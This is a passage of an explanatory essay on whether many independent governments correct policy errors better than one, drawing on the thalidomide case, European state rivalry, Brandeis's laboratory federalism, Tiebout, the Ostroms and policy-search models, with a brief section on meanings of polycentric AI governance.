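# Political fragmentation, error correction and the case for polycentric AI governance

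## What error correction between governments means

Error correction between governments is the process by which they use one another's experience to notice, abandon and replace harmful policies. Writers from the philosopher David Hume to the American judge Louis Brandeis and the political scientist Vincent Ostrom have argued that several independent authorities do this better than one, because the damage from a government's mistake stays within its borders, outsiders can see the policy fail, and the people who live under it can leave. The argument has returned in debates about who should regulate artificial intelligence and how much authority any one AI system should hold.

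Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s that caused severe birth defects, is a good first example. Governments handled it differently, and the results varied enormously.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan. Pharmacies sold it without a prescription, the company advertised it as completely harmless, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Distillers began selling it in Britain as Distaval in April 1958, according to The Conversation. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). If a woman took it during a window of about two weeks early in pregnancy, her child could be born with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. Many of the children also had damaged hearts, kidneys, eyes or ears.

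The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, on 12 September 1960. American law already required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency, reviewed the application and found the evidence poor. John Swann, a historian at the FDA, told The World (2013) that it looked more like testimonials than science. Kelsey kept asking for better studies despite repeated pressure from the company.

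On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four long-term users of thalidomide with signs of nerve damage in their hands and feet. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, Kelsey was wary of the drug partly because of reports like this. She had still not approved it in November 1961, when the paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the birth defects to it and Grünenthal took it off the German market.

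| Country | Sale began | Sale ended | Children affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | November 1957 | November 1961 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Britain | April 1958 | November 1961 | at least 1,000 |
| Canada | about spring 1961 | March 1962 | about 115 |
| United States | never | never on sale | 17 known |

The German total is the least settled. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives more than 2,500, while *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives some 5,000. The British and Canadian figures come from Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey*. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so if Americans had used thalidomide at the German rate, roughly 8,000 to 16,000 births would have been affected. This estimate is crude, but undercounting could not plausibly explain the gap between it and the recorded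 number of American cases.

Kelsey's refusal did not keep the drug out of the country. The law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for clinical trials, and Richardson-Merrell did so freely. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported children with deformities. That count is best treated as a minimum, because US Thalidomide Survivors, which rejects the story that America escaped, puts the doses that entered the country at 5 million in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*.

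The warning was also slow to reach the American public after Europe had it. Grünenthal told Richardson-Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was withdrawing the drug. Richardson-Merrell told Kelsey the next day and then wrote to 37 American doctors. Most of the public heard nothing until the *Washington Post* ran the story on 15 July 1962, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts.

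It is also unclear how much of the American success was due to the American system. Swann thinks the law worked. Helen Taussig, the Johns Hopkins cardiologist who investigated the European cases in early 1962, argued that the drug could have passed under the law as it stood. Both can be right, because the statute gave a reviewer the power to wait, which no West German official effectively had, and the reviewer happened to be someone who used it. East Germany, a centralised one-party state, also never approved the drug.

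### Five steps

The argument that many governments correct mistakes better than one is really a chain of five claims:

1. Jurisdictions (territories or bodies with authority to make their own rules) choose differently.
2. The harm from a bad choice stays inside the jurisdiction that made it.
3. The difference in results is visible.
4. Other jurisdictions copy the success or drop the failure.
5. In the meantime, people can leave.

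An argument from history needs evidence that each of these steps operated in the period it draws on. Showing that a divided region flourished is not enough, since it may have done so for other reasons, or even with half of these steps missing.

The later steps matter because dividing authority does not by itself reduce the average share of people harmed by a mistake. Suppose each of ten equally sized jurisdictions has a government with a one-in-ten chance of making a certain mistake. Under unified rule, where one authority with the same chance of error can impose a policy on the whole territory, there is a one-in-ten chance that everybody suffers. If the ten governments decide independently, the chance that all of them make the mistake falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 65 per cent, and the average share of the population that suffers is still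 a tenth. That average falls only if governments learn from one another or people leave. The protection against total disaster also depends on the ten choices being independent, and they are not independent when jurisdictions share the source of their mistake (a common-cause error).

Thalidomide passes some of these tests much better than others.

Governments differed less in their choices about thalidomide than the contrast between the United States and West Germany suggests. Dozens of countries allowed the drug, and much of the early case for its safety came from one company's thin studies.

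*Containment*, meaning that harm stays inside the jurisdiction that caused it, was about as good as it ever gets with thalidomide, because birth defects are not contagious. Even so, some harm crossed the Atlantic. In 1962 Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter in Arizona, took Distaval, the British brand of the drug, which her husband had brought home from London. When one jurisdiction's choice affects people outside it, the effect is called a spillover, and most policies produce more spillovers than drug approvals do.

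*Visibility* took almost five years, from the first affected birth in December 1956 to Lenz's warning, even though the deformity was very rare. A Munich gynaecologist who saw a case in 1959 could find no match in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. A drug that slightly raised the rate of some common illness might have escaped notice altogether.

The differences between countries did little to expose the cause, either. In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961, went through their mothers' case notes, and found one drug in common. Lenz identified the drug by questioning mothers in Germany. Each worked from cases in a single country. A German paediatrician named Weicker did compare countries. By August 1961 he had 20 cases, and five of the records mentioned Contergan, but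 he dropped the suspicion because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no phocomelia. With correct information about American policy, the same comparison would have counted heavily against the drug. Taussig later heard the sort of evidence Weicker had needed, that the epidemic had apparently spared the children of American servicemen, whose army hospitals did not use thalidomide.

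International comparison was most useful after the drug's withdrawal, because countries had withdrawn it at different times. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* describes how the end of the epidemic could be documented in each country according to its withdrawal date. In Germany, cases fell sharply after July and August 1962, eight to nine months after the withdrawal.

*Copying* was uneven. Britain acted in the same month as West Germany. Canada, which had the same reports, left the drug on sale until 2 March 1962, and a second article in The Conversation quotes the Canadian politician Waldo Monteith's explanation that the reports had been "sketchy". Changes in the law took longer still. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, though the United States had suffered least, while West Germany, which had suffered most, required more extensive safety checks only from 1978, according to *Contergan*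 by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one jurisdiction to others policy diffusion. The term covers bad policies as well as good ones, including the permission to sell thalidomide, which had spread to 46 countries.

Leaving did almost nothing to protect people from the drug itself, because people do not flee a danger they have not heard of. The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished exit, leaving a failing organisation, from voice, complaining from within it. Chessen used both. When she learned what she had taken, her doctor arranged an abortion at a local hospital, and she told a newspaper so that other mothers would know of the risk. The hospital cancelled the procedure under threat of prosecution. She fought for a legal abortion in Arizona, failed, and obtained one in Sweden. Exit required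 money, courage and a country willing to take her, and she lost her job because of the case. Anyone who claims that people could escape a bad government has to say which people could, and what they would have to give up.

### Fragmentation, federalism and polycentric governance

Writers on this subject often treat three arrangements as one. One of the three is political fragmentation, in which a region is divided among several independent governments and none can command the rest. West Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States were independent in this way when they dealt with thalidomide. No higher authority could have ordered Kelsey to approve the drug or Canada to withdraw it.

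Federalism divides authority among units that share a constitution, such as the American states or the German Länder. The units have their own powers, but a central government makes some decisions for all of them, and courts decide which powers belong to which level. Citizens can normally move between units without permission. In the United States, federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. Citizens can therefore leave a unit of a federation more easily than they can leave an independent state, but the unit's independence is less secure.

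Polycentric governance is the broadest of the terms. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defined it in 1961 to describe the many local governments in American metropolitan areas. Ostrom's *Polycentricity* restates their definition as many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. The fuller wording, reproduced in Tufts University's *Polycentrism*, adds that the centres take each other into account: they compete, make contracts, cooperate, and can turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Most later writers also expect some shared rules that apply to the whole system. In ordinary decentralisation, by contrast, a central authority hands out some of its power and may take it back.

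A system can be polycentric and still correct errors badly, because the term describes a structure. The political scientist Michael McGinnis points out that the 1961 paper left open whether the centres in a given case really act independently, and did not presume that an orderly result would follow.

Given these distinctions, the thalidomide case gives some support to both having many governments and having strong central authority, but at different scales. Between countries, it shows the value of deciding separately. Within the United States, a single national regulator made the decision, so Kelsey's refusal covered all fifty states. If each state had licensed drugs itself, Richardson-Merrell would have needed only one lenient state's approval to begin selling, and tablets could have been carried from there into other states more easily than from overseas.

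### Three meanings of "polycentric AI governance"

The phrase "polycentric AI governance" is just as loose. It can refer to three different arrangements, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

The most familiar form is many governments regulating AI, each with its own rules for the companies that build or sell it. The regulation of thalidomide is a fairly close parallel. A regulator examines a product that people elsewhere already use, and may decide to wait and see what happens to them. Whether the parallel holds depends heavily on whether governments can keep a product out of countries that haven't approved it, since software crosses borders more easily than pills do.

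Others mean many developers and AI systems under different forms of control, so that no one company or model dominates. The independent centres are then firms and machines, and governments may play little part. Evidence that American states learn from each other's laws would be little help in judging whether rival developers correct each other's mistakes. The thalidomide record is discouraging here, because having many sellers did not protect patients. Companies sold the same molecule under dozens of brand names. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, ran his own toxicity tests on animals and remarked that the drug might have looked harmless only because the animals had absorbed so little of it, but the company kept selling it.

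The most speculative use of the phrase concerns a governing AI, a hypothetical system that a society has entrusted with making or enforcing its rules. Governance would then be polycentric if communities could keep different rules and people could move between them, even with one system over all of them. This is more like decentralisation than a continent of independent states. Kelsey could keep refusing a drug that dozens of countries had accepted, because nobody outside the United States had the authority to overrule her. Communities under a governing AI could keep their different rules only with its permission, unless something the system could not override guaranteed them. The history of rival kingdoms is therefore weak evidence about such an arrangement. Large unified states that let their provinces experiment, and sometimes stopped the experiments, are a closer comparison.

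## The case for many governments

Three groups of writers, working mostly separately, have made the case for many governments. Philosophers and historians have written about Europe's rival states, American lawyers and economists about federalism, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom about local government and shared resources. Their arguments rely on different mechanisms. Hume, for instance, was mostly interested in how opinions spread, and the economist Charles Tiebout in people moving house.

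### Rival states in Europe

Hume claimed in *The Rise of Arts and Sciences* (1742) that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". Part of his reason was that neighbours try to outdo each other. But he thought it mattered more that small territories limit the power of rulers and the authority of famous thinkers.

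He argued that rulers of large countries become tyrants gradually. Each act of violence first affects a distant part of the country, so most people neither notice nor get angry. Even if everyone is discontented, no province dares to revolt first, because none knows what the others intend. In a small country, everybody hears of an abuse at once, and people see enough of their ruler to know his weaknesses.

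Hume thought that a great reputation could stop people thinking as effectively as a king could, and that borders limited this power too. Jealous neighbours examine each other's fashions closely before accepting them, so a popular opinion meets resistance wherever it clashes with local prejudice. He thought an idea that overcomes every nation's prejudices is probably true, or at least strongly resembles the truth. His example was the physics of Descartes, which had swept France in the late seventeenth century until other nations found its weak points. Foreigners also gave Newton's theory its most severe scrutiny. In China, by contrast, the authority of Confucius had spread easily across the empire, and nobody dared to dispute what their ancestors had accepted.

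This filter only catches errors that some nations do not share. Hume himself supplied a counterexample in the medieval Church, which he described as really one large state, and which let its schools teach only the philosophy of Aristotle. Europe had many kingdoms at the time, but their borders did not help because the schools on both sides answered to the same authority.

A footnote in the essay further complicates the contrast with China. Hume granted that the Chinese were happy, rich and well governed, and attributed this to their lack of dangerous neighbours. The emperor could neglect his army, which left it too weak to put down a general revolt, so he had to keep his governors within the law. Hume thought such a monarchy might be the best of all governments if it could defend itself, but the Manchus had conquered China a century earlier. By the same reasoning, rivalry between states gives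 each ruler an army that he can also use at home. Hume thought division helped learning, but he did not think it made people better off in every respect.

He also wrote that no genius could design the laws of a large society by reflection alone. Many people had to contribute, and they had to correct their first mistakes as they experienced the problems these caused. Once free states had worked out good laws, monarchies could copy them.

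Montesquieu added the idea of exit, that rulers are restrained when their subjects can take wealth elsewhere. *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) makes a geographical argument much like Hume's, that Asia's great plains suit despotic empires while Europe's natural barriers make for middle-sized states under law. Its passage on the bill of exchange is more original. The bill was a written order to pay that let merchants hold their wealth in a form princes could not easily find, and move it abroad. Medieval rulers had habitually extorted money from Jewish merchants, whom Montesquieu credited with inventing the bill. He thought rulers then discovered that seizing property was no longer profitable, and had to govern more sensibly than they had intended. Historians now regard the story about the inventors as a legend, but the mechanism does not depend on it. People need not emigrate for it to work,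 but they do need movable wealth, which most Europeans did not have.

The economic historian Eric Jones turned these suggestions into a theory of Europe's growth in *The European Miracle* (1981). He described Europe as a "states system", a group of states in which none could absorb the rest, and compared it to insurance. A bad emperor could set back a whole empire, but a bad king in Europe set back only one kingdom, and the others could later make up the loss. Jones also thought these states traded with and borrowed from each other enough to gain many of the advantages of a single large economy.

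In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, asks why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. He estimates that Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, and that no later power came close. He examines the most promising attempts, from Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars, and concludes that hardly any had a realistic chance. In China, by contrast, successive dynasties rebuilt the empire. Scheidel argues that Rome benefited later Europeans most by disappearing, because this left them with competing states, and with power inside each state divided among kings, nobles, bishops and self-governing towns. He acknowledges that the harms included centuries of war. Whether political division made Europe more inventive is a separate question that needs better evidence than a comparison between Europe and China.

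### The treasure fleets and Columbus

The usual illustration of this theory comes from the geographer Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven enormous fleets under the admiral Zheng He to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. Then a faction opposed to the voyages won a power struggle at court and ended them. In Diamond's account, China's unity made the decision irreversible, because the court abandoned the shipyards and there was no other Chinese government that could have kept sending ships and shown that stopping was a mistake.

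Columbus could seek backing from several rulers. The king of Portugal turned him down in the mid-1480s. He then tried two Spanish noblemen and also asked Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain, who refused at first but later agreed. His brother took the proposal to England and France. Diamond argues that the voyage might never have happened if any one of the rulers who refused had governed all of Europe.

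Historians have objected to nearly every part of this contrast.

The Ming court reversed its decision to end the voyages once, without a rival's example to follow. The Yongle emperor, who had launched the fleets, died in 1424, and his successor cancelled them, but the next emperor sent out the seventh fleet a few years later. The ban on private overseas trade was a separate policy, which the dynasty's founder had introduced decades before Zheng He sailed. Smugglers evaded it on a large scale, and in 1567 the court legalised private trade from a port in Fujian. This error correction was slow, but it happened under unified rule.

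Stopping the fleets may not have been an error. It looks like one mainly because we know what Europeans later did with ships. Edward Dreyer's *Zheng He* (2007) argues that the fleets were meant to display Chinese power and bring foreign rulers into the tribute system. The voyages were very expensive and followed routes that merchants had used for centuries. The government was also paying for a new capital at Beijing and campaigns against the Mongols, so an official who wanted the money spent elsewhere had a good case.

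Columbus, however, was mistaken. According to the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, he put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, when the true distance is about 10,600. The experts who advised against him correctly thought that he had badly underestimated the voyage. He survived because he reached a continent that neither he nor they knew about.

The two noblemen also pose a problem for Diamond, because both were subjects of the Crown of Castile. Applying to them did not mean going to another government. One of them, the Duke of Medinaceli, later claimed that he had been willing to pay for the ships and had referred Columbus to Isabella. Their role fits Scheidel's point about divided power within states better than Diamond's point about several states.

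The remaining claim is modest: a project has more chances of approval in a divided region. Under unified rule, it needs the approval of one particular court, whereas in a divided region any court will do. If five courts each had an independent one-in-five chance of approving a given voyage, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 67 per cent. The figure is the same for foolish and wise voyages, so division gets more projects tried but does not select the good ones. Columbus's voyage greatly benefited Spain, but the people of the Americas, who bore the worst of the consequences, had not agreed to it.

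### Mokyr's market for ideas

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks political division was necessary for Europe's scientific and industrial rise but far from sufficient. Other regions had many governments for long periods without comparable results. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that Europe also had a single community of scholars that crossed political borders.

Mokyr describes intellectual life as a market in which thinkers try to persuade others. Their reward is mostly reputation, which could bring a post at a court or university. Political division helped thinkers with unpopular ideas. Rulers and churches often wanted to suppress such ideas, but doing so across Europe required them to act together, and they were usually too busy fighting each other. A writer banned by one government could print in another's territory. Courts also competed for famous scholars, who could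 threaten to leave.

Under the same division but without the shared community, an astronomer in a small kingdom would have only that kingdom's few astronomers to write for. Years of observation take the same effort however many people read the results, so far fewer people would think the work worth doing. A prince who wanted a distinguished mathematician at court could not judge mathematics himself, so he would have to rely on the opinions of other mathematicians. If they all depended on him for their salaries, he would learn little from their praise.

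Europe's scholars solved both problems through a network they called the Republic of Letters, whose members exchanged letters and books across borders. Printing and better postal services kept it going, and Latin was its common language. Members were expected to publish their findings and open them to criticism from strangers. Of the five steps, the rival states supplied different choices and somewhere to go, and the scholars supplied most of the visibility and copying.

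If Mokyr is right, the number of governments in a region is a poor guide to how well it will correct its errors. Ten governments whose experts never read each other's work may do worse than one government with a lively scientific press. But a shared scholarly community is also a danger, because scholars who read the same books can make the same mistakes, as they did in Hume's account of the medieval schools.

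### Brandeis's laboratory

American states are already connected by a shared language, market and constitution. The best-known argument for using them to test policies is Justice Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), a Supreme Court case about Oklahoma's licensing of ice companies.

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business. Anyone entering it needed a licence, and a state commission could refuse one if existing firms met local needs. A man named Liebmann went into the business in Oklahoma City without a licence, and a licensed competitor sued to stop him. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. They held that ice was an ordinary private trade and that a state could not take away a constitutional liberty by calling the law an experiment.

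Louis Brandeis, joined by Harlan Stone, dissented without claiming that Oklahoma's law was good. The country was in the Depression, and some businessmen believed that industries needed controls on new entrants to stop overproduction. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right, that the remedy might be worse than the disease, and that the obstacles to success looked impossible to overcome. He concluded that governments should be free to find out. Brandeis noted that physical science had advanced for two centuries by trial and error, and that people still remembered when "as impossible as flying" was a common expression. He saw it as an advantage of federalism that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

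Ten days after the decision, the Harvard economist Sumner Slichter, whose book Brandeis had cited, correctly predicted in a letter of thanks that the last two paragraphs of Brandeis's dissent would become a legal classic (Slichter, 1932). According to the reference entry *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the majority opinion, but later decisions have effectively superseded it.

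People who quote Brandeis's sentence about laboratories often overlook its ending, which presents the absence of risk to other states as something federalism provides. That risk depends on the policy. Oklahoma's ice licensing posed little risk to other states because ice is heavy, melts, and is mostly sold near where it is made, so if licensing raised the price, Oklahomans would pay. A state that relaxed its pollution rules or bank supervision could easily do damage elsewhere.

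Containment also does not protect the people inside the experiment, which was the majority's concern. Brandeis's condition "if its citizens choose" provides only collective consent, and Liebmann had not chosen a law that shut him out of his trade.

A state's experiment may also teach very little if nobody compares its results with those of other states. In the U.S. Supreme Court's record of the lawyers' arguments, the company claimed that the ice trade had improved since 1925. Liebmann's side answered that the firms could and should have made the same improvements without the law, and that the law's real purpose was to protect a few large interests. Neither argument, as the record summarises it, compared Oklahoma with states that left the trade open. Finally, Brandeis wanted "the States and the Nation" alike to have the power to experiment. He objected to his fellow judges imposing one economic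 doctrine on all the states and on Congress, so his dissent is not an argument against federal action.

### Moving between towns

Tiebout's "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956) addresses the problem that a government cannot easily learn how much of a public good, such as a park or street lighting, to provide. People can enjoy the good whether or not they admit to wanting it, so they have a reason to understate its value to them if admitting it would raise their taxes. Tiebout replied, without relying on experiments, that for local services people show what they want by choosing where to live.

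Suppose two towns have a hundred households each, and in both towns half the households want expensive schools and half want low taxes. Whatever the two councils decide, fifty households in each town get a policy they don't want. But if one council chooses expensive schools and the other low taxes, and the dissatisfied households swap towns, everybody gets what they want.

For this to work in general, Tiebout assumed the following:

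- People can move freely and do move to the town that suits them best.
- They know what every town charges and provides.
- There are many towns to choose from.
- Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
- No town's services help or harm people in other towns.
- Each town has an ideal size, at which it provides its services most cheaply.
- Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose some.

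He knew these conditions were extreme. The fourth is the most obviously false, and this matters a great deal because most people's choice of town depends on work. The fifth is another form of Brandeis's no-risk condition.

Even where its assumptions roughly hold, Tiebout's model explains how people sort themselves among towns but not how a government learns. It treats each town's package of taxes and services as more or less fixed. Families can protect themselves by leaving a badly run town without having to persuade anyone, but the town may remain badly run for those who stay. An account of how exit corrects errors must also explain why a government would care that people are leaving.

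In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation called market-preserving federalism. He started from the dilemma that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. He argued that dividing power can help, but only under five conditions. Each level of government needs its own defined area of authority. The lower governments need the main responsibility for regulating the economy. They must not be able to put up trade barriers against each other. They must face a "hard budget constraint", meaning they cannot print money or count on a rescue when they overspend. And the division of authority has to be durable, so that the central government cannot cancel it at will.

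If these conditions hold, a province that drives away business loses revenue and must absorb the loss, so its government has a strong reason to change course. If the central government always covers the deficit, the whole country pays for the province's mistake, which can then continue for years. A federal constitution does not guarantee these conditions. Weingast thought that nineteenth-century America met them and that several countries with federal constitutions did not. He also counted eighteenth-century England as federal in practice, though no constitution described it that way.

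Weingast's theory requires a central government that is strong enough to keep the provinces from closing their borders to trade but unable to take their powers away. He saw this difficulty and argued that these limits hold only when citizens broadly agree on what they are and will punish a government that crosses them. Such a system is harder to set up than to recognise after it has worked for a century. A province that fears losing investors will also try to please them, and they may not want what the other residents want.

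### The Ostroms

In a 1961 paper, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that different services work best at different scales. A neighbourhood can look after its own playground, but air pollution drifts over a whole region, so any single boundary will be too large for some purposes and too small for others. They were replying to reformers who saw American metropolitan areas as chaotic and wanted to merge the hundreds of overlapping councils, school boards and water districts that a big city and its suburbs might have.

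They also separated the decision to provide a service from its production. Lakewood, a new city in Los Angeles County, bought policing and other services from the county under contract. It kept control over what it paid for without running its own police department. This weakens one of the strongest objections to small governments, that they cannot afford specialised staff and equipment.

Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' claim on police forces, where the usual view was that large, professional departments outperform small ones. Beginning in 1970, she and her students compared three independent suburbs of Indianapolis, each with a small police department, with adjoining neighbourhoods that the city's large department patrolled. They chose neighbourhoods with similar housing and residents, so that the size of the department would be the main difference. They asked residents whether they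 had been victims of crime, whether they had called the police, how quickly officers came, and what they thought of the service. The suburbs with small departments did better on most measures.

These suburbs were fairly comfortable, so small departments might only suit people with few problems. A second study therefore compared two poor, mostly Black villages outside Chicago with similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The researchers estimated that the city spent about fourteen times as much on policing those neighbourhoods as the villages spent on their own policing. Village residents nonetheless reported service about as good, or in some respects better.

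In the mid-1970s Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker surveyed policing in 80 metropolitan areas and found little of the duplication that reformers complained about. Separate departments rarely patrolled the same streets, and small ones often shared crime laboratories, training and radio dispatch with larger agencies. This mix of small-scale patrols and large-scale laboratories is what the 1961 paper would lead one to expect.

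These studies are stronger evidence than anything in the argument about Columbus because they compare similar places. But they are not experiments, since nobody assigned families to suburbs at random, and residents' ratings partly reflect their prior expectations. The studies also measure departments' performance at only one point in time. They are good evidence against the belief that consolidation always improves policing, but they do not show that small departments notice mistakes sooner or copy each other's successes.

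Elinor Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage such resources. Andersson and Ostrom (2007), in *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes*, applied polycentric theory to the governance of natural resources. Ostrom's hardest case was the climate, where containment fails completely because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. The standard conclusion was that only a global treaty could work.

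In a 2010 paper in *Global Environmental Change*, Elinor Ostrom argued against waiting for a global agreement to cut emissions. Many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, so cities and states have their own reasons to act. Their attempts would show which policies worked, and people who saw others cutting emissions would be more willing to do so themselves. She also listed the problems: factories might move to places with laxer rules, policies might conflict, some governments would leave the work to others, and some people might dishonestly sell reductions that had never happened. She did not think that local efforts could replace a global agreement.

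Brandeis defended experiments because they put no one else at risk, whereas Ostrom was defending them for a problem in which anyone's failure puts everyone else at risk. Experiments can still produce knowledge under those conditions, but they cannot protect governments that choose well from the bad choices of others.

### When searching separately pays

Most of these writers assume that more experiments are better without saying how much better, or for which problems. Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) tried to answer both questions with mathematics and computer simulations in *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*. They found that the benefit of dividing up the search first rises and then falls as the problem gets harder.

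Their model, as Chang and Harrington describe it in a survey of computer models of organisations, treats a policy as a list of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes something to performance, and the contribution depends on that choice and on K others. The score of the whole policy is the average:

v(x) = (1/N) × [v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N]

The computer draws the contributions at random. When K is zero, the choices do not affect each other, so a government can improve them one at a time until it reaches the best policy. As K rises, the choices interact, and governments can get stuck before reaching the best policy.

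Suppose a government faces two yes-or-no choices. Saying no to both scores 5, yes only to the first scores 3, yes only to the second scores 4, and yes to both scores 8. A government that starts with two noes and changes one choice at a time, only when the change raises its score, will stay at 5 because either change would lower it. A government that starts with one yes can reach 8 in a single step. Searching in parallel helps because governments that start in different places get stuck in different places, and some do not get stuck.

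Kollman and his co-authors compared four ways of organising the search. Every unit faces the same problem.

| Rule | Who searches | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Full centralisation | The central authority alone | Every unit must adopt what it finds |
| Full decentralisation | Each unit separately | Each keeps its own policy, and nobody shares |
| Best adoption | Each unit separately, for a set time | The centre imposes the best policy on all units at once |
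| Incremental adoption | Each unit separately, for a set time | The centre moves all units towards the best policy one choice at a time |

When the units are as capable as the centre, best adoption always beats full centralisation. The gain is largest for problems of intermediate difficulty. It is small for easy problems, because a single searcher would find the answer anyway, and for very hard ones, because each unit gets stuck on a mediocre policy and these policies are all about equally good. If the centre searches better than the units, full centralisation can do better on very easy and very hard problems.

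Incremental adoption always did better than best adoption, in which a unit has to copy another's whole policy and loses everything it has learned. Changing one choice at a time lets a unit keep whatever still works and sometimes find a combination that nobody had tried. This advantage too was greatest for moderately hard problems.

Adding more governments to the search for good policies brings diminishing returns. If each government independently draws a policy whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n draws has an average quality of n/(n+1), which is 0.5 for one government, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. Most of the benefit comes from the first few governments, so this argument gives little reason to prefer fifty to ten.

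Some of the model's assumptions favour decentralisation. Everyone can see exactly how well each policy performs, and no unit's choices hurt another. The model also represents a federation with an active centre. In both of the rules that combine separate search with sharing, a central authority orders the units to adopt what the others have found. Hume's example had no such authority, since nobody could have ordered the French to give up Descartes. The model therefore supports Brandeis, or a national government that runs trials in its provinces, more directly than it supports Hume.

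Copying is less reliable when it is voluntary. Chang and Harrington modelled a chain of shops in which managers of a decentralised chain may adopt each other's ideas. As each manager adapts to local customers, the shops become less alike, and one shop's good idea gradually stops being useful to the rest. A head office that imposes the same practices everywhere keeps the shops similar enough to learn from each other. The centralised chain does better when local markets are fairly alike, when customers care a lot about how a shop is run, and in the short run. It can also stay ahead when conditions change often, contrary to the common belief that volatility calls for decentralisation. In stable conditions, decentralisation usually does better in the long run, because the best practices differ from place to place.

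Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, reach a related result for governments: decentralisation produces more learning about policies only if the districts are sufficiently alike. This is in tension with the rest of the case for many governments, which depends on them differing enough to try different things and to avoid all making the same mistake. But if they differ too much, a success in one place is weak evidence of what would happen in another.

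## The case for one government

The case for many governments rests on the assumption that governments free to experiment will do so. Since about 1980, economists and legal scholars have built models in which independent governments often don't experiment, and a central authority tries more policies than they do. Defenders of unified rule add that a central authority can apply a successful policy everywhere, and that some harms will continue until it steps in because no locality gains enough from stopping them to act alone.

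### Free-riding on experiments

When a state tries out a policy, it alone suffers if the policy fails, but every state can copy the policy if it succeeds. Each state therefore does better if another goes first. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, brought this problem into the study of federalism by considering politicians who want to keep their jobs. A governor whose trial fails may lose the next election, while one who waits can adopt whatever worked in a neighboring state.

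Suppose ten states are considering a new job-training scheme. A proper trial would cost the host state $5 million, and the result would be worth $1 million to each of the ten. The trial would be worth $10 million in total, but no state would run it because the host would lose $4 million. A central government that answered to all ten states would run it because their combined benefit exceeds the cost.

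Even a trial that cost only $800,000 might not happen. Any state would run it if it were sure that no other state would, but each would rather leave it to someone else. One keen state might go ahead, but if the states are all alike and cannot coordinate, each will run the trial with a probability of only about 2.4 per cent, the point at which running it and waiting are equally attractive. There is then a 78 per cent chance that nobody runs it, compared with 64 per cent if there were only two states, so adding states makes the trial less likely.

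Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, models when this effect is strong enough to favour central government. In each of two periods, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an untried one, whose results in the two regions are correlated. If the correlation is high, each region can learn most of what it wants to know from the other's trial, so both are tempted to wait. A central government gets more use out of each trial and therefore runs more of them, and its lead grows with the number of regions. Copying can be easy. Strumpf mentions ten states that copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

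Waiting is often wise for a single government, as it was for the United States with thalidomide. But if every regulator always waited for other countries' experience, no country would have any experience to share, and good drugs would stay off the market along with bad ones.

The other nine states could solve the free-rider problem by paying the host. If each gave it $500,000, the host would receive $4.5 million plus its own $1 million benefit, and the $5.5 million total would exceed the cost of the trial. But each state would prefer the other eight to pay, so the host would have to withhold its results from states that hadn't paid, or a national government would have to collect the money.

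Strumpf's model also gives independent regions a possible advantage when several untried policies are available. A region can then learn more by testing a policy that its neighbour is not testing, so the regions may try different policies at once, while the model's central government can try only one at a time. Ambition might encourage experiments too, since a governor with a famous success can run for higher office. But Strumpf found that political motives can reduce experimentation, depending on how the model represents elections.

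### Trials run from the centre

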